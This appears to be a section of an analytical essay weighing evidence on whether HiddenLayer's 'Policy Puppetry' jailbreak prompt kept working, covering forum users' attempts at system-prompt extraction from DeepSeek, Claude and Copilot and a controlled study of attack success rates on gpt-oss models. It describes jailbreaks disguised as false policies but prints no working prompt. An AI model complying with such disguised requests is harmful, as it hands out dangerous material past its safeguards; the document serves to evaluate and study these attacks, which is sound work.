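HiddenLayer's motive to exaggerate does not make its claims false. Readers could check for themselves whether the prompt worked, and forum users began trying it at once, with mixed results. The motive matters more for two claims that benefited HiddenLayer and that readers could not check, namely that the attack was the first of its kind and that customers needed an outside detector. The company supplied no comparison with older jailbreaks to support the first claim and no detection rates to support the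 second. When TerryBenedict asked on the forum exactly how the product would stop such attacks, nobody in the thread answered.

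## Whether it kept working: user reports and controlled tests

Readers of the Hacker News thread *The Policy Puppetry Prompt* tried HiddenLayer's prompt for themselves, and their results conflicted.

| User | Model or service | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| x0054 | DeepSeek R1 and V3 (hosted), and several unnamed models run locally | Failed |
| ramon156 | Claude | Failed with several variants; Claude declined to reveal its system prompt |
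| krunck | Microsoft Copilot | Failed; Copilot replied that it couldn't chat about this |
| bambax | DeepSeek V3, through OpenRouter | Worked; the model produced what looked like a system prompt |
| bambax | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through OpenRouter | Worked; the supposed system prompt was different each time |

OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface. User results conflict most directly for DeepSeek V3 and Claude. With each, one user failed to get the jailbreak to work and another succeeded.

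These reports are anecdotes, and none of the users gave a success rate or their settings. Both of bambax's successes were in extracting a system prompt, so they have no bearing on HiddenLayer's more serious claim that the attack produced instructions for weapons. HiddenLayer used a separate version of the prompt for extraction, and McCauley and colleagues wrote that this version did not work on the more advanced reasoning models. x0054 did not say which version failed on R1, a reasoning model. If it was the extraction version, the failure may be unsurprising.

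The trials also lacked a control. A harmful answer is evidence that a jailbreak works only if the model refuses the same request without it. One user, jimbobthemighty, reported that Perplexity, an AI search service, answered "the Question" without any jailbreak.

### Why the results could differ without a fix

x0054 suspected that the companies had already patched the flaw, and ramon156 called Claude's refusals a "fix". That is possible, but x0054's own report partly counts against it. The prompt also failed on models running on x0054's own computer, which no developer could have patched. Those failures probably had another cause. The local models may simply not have been among the 21 on HiddenLayer's list.

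Chance could explain some of the disagreement. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time. According to the *FAQ* for garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses, "a single test isn't very informative" for this reason, and the tool collects several answers to every prompt. If a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts, someone who tries it three times has a 34% chance of getting only refusals ($0.7^3$) and could easily conclude that the company had patched it.

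Results also depend on how a user reaches the model, because consumer apps often have filters that the programming interface lacks. The message krunck got from Copilot, which offered to save the chat and start a new one, reads like a stock notice from the app, so a filter may have stopped the exchange whether or not the model would have complied. Another user, wavemode, said a telltale sign of such filters is an answer that starts to appear and is then replaced. krunck did not mention seeing this, so the cause is uncertain.

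An app's system prompt can also change how the model behaves. *AI Social Engineering*, an article on a United Nations University site, reports that the security vendor SPLX tested GPT-5 with more than 1,000 hostile prompts. The model failed 89% of the tests with no system prompt and 43% with a basic one. The article gives the vendor's figures secondhand and does not mention Policy Puppetry, but a gap that large would be enough for two honest users to report different results from the same model.

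The two users who tried DeepSeek V3 may not have used the same model. The reply bambax posted refers to "DeepSeek V3 Base", the name of a model DeepSeek released without safety training. If bambax used that version, the prompt had few safeguards to bypass. But the name could equally have come from the prompt, which has a space for the model's name.

The "leaked" system prompts are doubtful. A real system prompt is a fixed text, apart from details such as the date, but bambax got a slightly different one from Claude each time. The version bambax posted gave the current date as 24 January 2024, more than a year before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. bambax guessed that Anthropic might have written the prompt on that date, but Claude more likely invented it. DeepSeek gave the CERT Coordination Center the same explanation for a different jailbreak. There may also have been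 nothing to leak, because a request through an API often has no system prompt unless the programmer supplies one.

Even the successes are therefore uncertain. The prompt got Claude to play along with a request for a secret, whereas ramon156 got refusals, but that doesn't mean Claude revealed one.

### A controlled test on two OpenAI models

A better test came about six months later. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared its own jailbreaks with existing ones, including HiddenLayer's published template. The researchers copied the template from HiddenLayer's post and inserted each harmful request into it.

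Their main targets were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025, four months after HiddenLayer's announcement. OpenAI trained them with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about the developer's safety rules before it answers. Neither model was on HiddenLayer's list, so this tested whether the template worked on new models.

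The researchers used 1,883 harmful requests from five public collections:

- StrongREJECT has 313 detailed questions that call for a specific harmful answer.
- AdvBench has 520 instructions, and any answer that tries to comply is meant to count as a success.
- HarmBench has 400 requests across a range of subjects.
- CatQA has 550 questions, spread evenly over 11 categories of harm.
- JBB-Behaviors has 100 requests, chosen to represent many kinds of misuse.

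Chen and colleagues calculated an attack success rate for each collection by averaging the results of four automated judges, since people can disagree about what counts as harmful. The first judge counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrases. The second is Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, and the third is a classifier that comes with HarmBench. The fourth grades an answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counts any score above 0.1 as a success.

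The table gives the average of the four judges, in per cent, for requests made plainly and for the same requests inside the template.

| Collection | gpt-oss-20b, plain | gpt-oss-20b, template | gpt-oss-120b, plain | gpt-oss-120b, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 2.63 |
| AdvBench | 0.00 | 2.95 | 0.00 | 2.78 |
| HarmBench | 2.19 | 28.50 | 1.09 | 28.88 |
| CatQA | 0.82 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 4.50 |
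| JBB-Behaviors | 1.00 | 6.25 | 2.38 | 10.89 |

For the smaller model, the average over the five collections is

$$\frac{1.43 + 2.95 + 28.50 + 1.77 + 6.25}{5} = 8.18\%$$

The template's average success rate across the collections was about 8% on the smaller model and 9.94% on the larger one. On the smaller model, more than a quarter of the HarmBench requests succeeded, so the 8% average understates how well the jailbreak still worked there. Without HarmBench the average falls to 3.1%, and only JBB-Behaviors had a rate close to 8%. Counting requests instead of collections gives almost the same overall rate, about 150 successes in 1,883, and about 114 of those came from HarmBench's 400 requests. Chen and colleagues overlooked this in their own summary, where they put the template's success rates "below 10%", and they did not explain why HarmBench was so different.

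The HarmBench figure depends partly on the judge. For gpt-oss-20b, the search for refusal phrases gave a rate of 35.5%, Llama Guard 33.75% and the graded score 31.75%, but HarmBench's own classifier gave 13%. That classifier's stricter instructions exclude vague or very short answers, and answers that discuss the harmful behaviour without providing it. It was the strictest judge of the template on all five collections, and using its verdicts alone would lower gpt-oss-20b's average from 8.2% to 4.5%.

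The answers were also fairly mild. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harm score on HarmBench was about 0.12 for gpt-oss-20b. Refusals lower that average, but even if all of the harm came from the 31.75% of answers that passed the 0.1 threshold, those answers would average no more than 0.37. Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks that disguise a request tend to dilute it, so the model doesn't refuse but gives an indirect, less harmful answer. In a small check, five people rated the answers to the template for 40 of the JBB-Behaviors requests and gave them an average score of zero.

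Still, the template raised the success rate above that of plain requests on every collection and for both models. Even by the strictest judge's count, an unmodified prompt that had been public for months drew 52 harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b on HarmBench.

Another published jailbreak, AutoRAN, did considerably better in the same test, with an average success rate of about 32% on gpt-oss-20b. It uses a second model to rewrite each request. Chen and colleagues' own strongest attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on all five collections. Policy Puppetry's low rates therefore can't be explained by gpt-oss being hard to jailbreak in general.

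### What the test leaves open

HiddenLayer never published a success rate for any model, so these figures don't show that the prompt went from working on everything in April 2025 to mostly failing by October.

Another, simpler explanation for the low rates is that the template may never have worked well on OpenAI's reasoning models. HiddenLayer had already needed to change its standard prompt for o1 and o3-mini, and gpt-oss is a later family of these models. McCauley and colleagues described such models as only "slightly more resilient" and the changes as "minor", but later in the same post they called the requests for Gemini 2.5 and o1 "quite a bit more complex". Chen and colleagues report no such changes for gpt-oss. Their test was therefore a fair check of the claim that a single prompt works almost everywhere, but a poor measure of what someone willing to adapt the prompt could achieve.

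OpenAI may also have trained gpt-oss to recognise the template, which had been public for months when the models came out. Or deliberative alignment, which has the models check requests against rules they learned in training, may have helped them recognise false policies in general. The second explanation would be more important, because it would mean protection against versions that nobody has written yet. Testing the models on newly worded false policies would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues tested only the published wording.

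The settings probably made the template look a little weaker than it would be in practice. In the main tests, the models always chose the most likely next word, which removes most of the chance variation that affected the forum trials. Under ordinary settings, an attacker can resend the same prompt and needs only one success. However, Chen and colleagues ran the models without the outside filters that a company might add to a finished product.

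The results also may not extend to other open-weight models. Chen and colleagues concentrated on gpt-oss partly because of its strong safety record, and the attack could well succeed more often against a model with weaker safety training.

The largest gap in the evidence is for the chatbots most people use. Nobody appears to have published a test of HiddenLayer's template on a proprietary model released after April 2025, which includes all current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A revised version of Chen and colleagues' paper reports tests on GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Opus 4.8. Although the researchers already had HiddenLayer's template, they reported results on these models only for two of their own attacks, which succeeded on 29% to 65% of the JBB-Behaviors requests. These results show that the models could be jailbroken, but not whether HiddenLayer's prompt would do it.

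### A fixed prompt and the weakness behind it

HiddenLayer published one exact wording, but its claim was about a technique, which McCauley and colleagues called easy to adapt to new models. A model that refuses that wording may still comply with another prompt that uses the same technique. Failed attempts with the original prompt therefore neither refute nor support HiddenLayer's later claim that the flaw cannot be patched.

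Research on other jailbreaks suggests that fixed prompts lose effectiveness while attackers who revise their prompts keep succeeding. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that confirmed jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 came almost entirely from attacks that adapted to the model's refusals. Fixed templates and encodings succeeded on less than 0.2% of attempts, though the templates did not include Policy Puppetry. The pattern was less clear for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, on which persuasive rewording without feedback from the model succeeded on 7.6% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the adaptive search. Franco did not run the fixed templates on that model and used a different attacking model for it, so the change of attacker may explain part of the difference.

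A new release can be less safe than the last. The two kinds of attack tried on all three models succeeded in 8.2% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.7% against its predecessor, Fable 5. A template that fails on one version of a model could therefore work again, unchanged, on the next.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding about style suggests that in 2026 models could still mistake a user's text for trusted instructions. To show that a model no longer makes this mistake, a developer would need to test it against false policies in many wordings, including some that an attacker revised after each refusal. Chen and colleagues' figures cover only one wording on two models.
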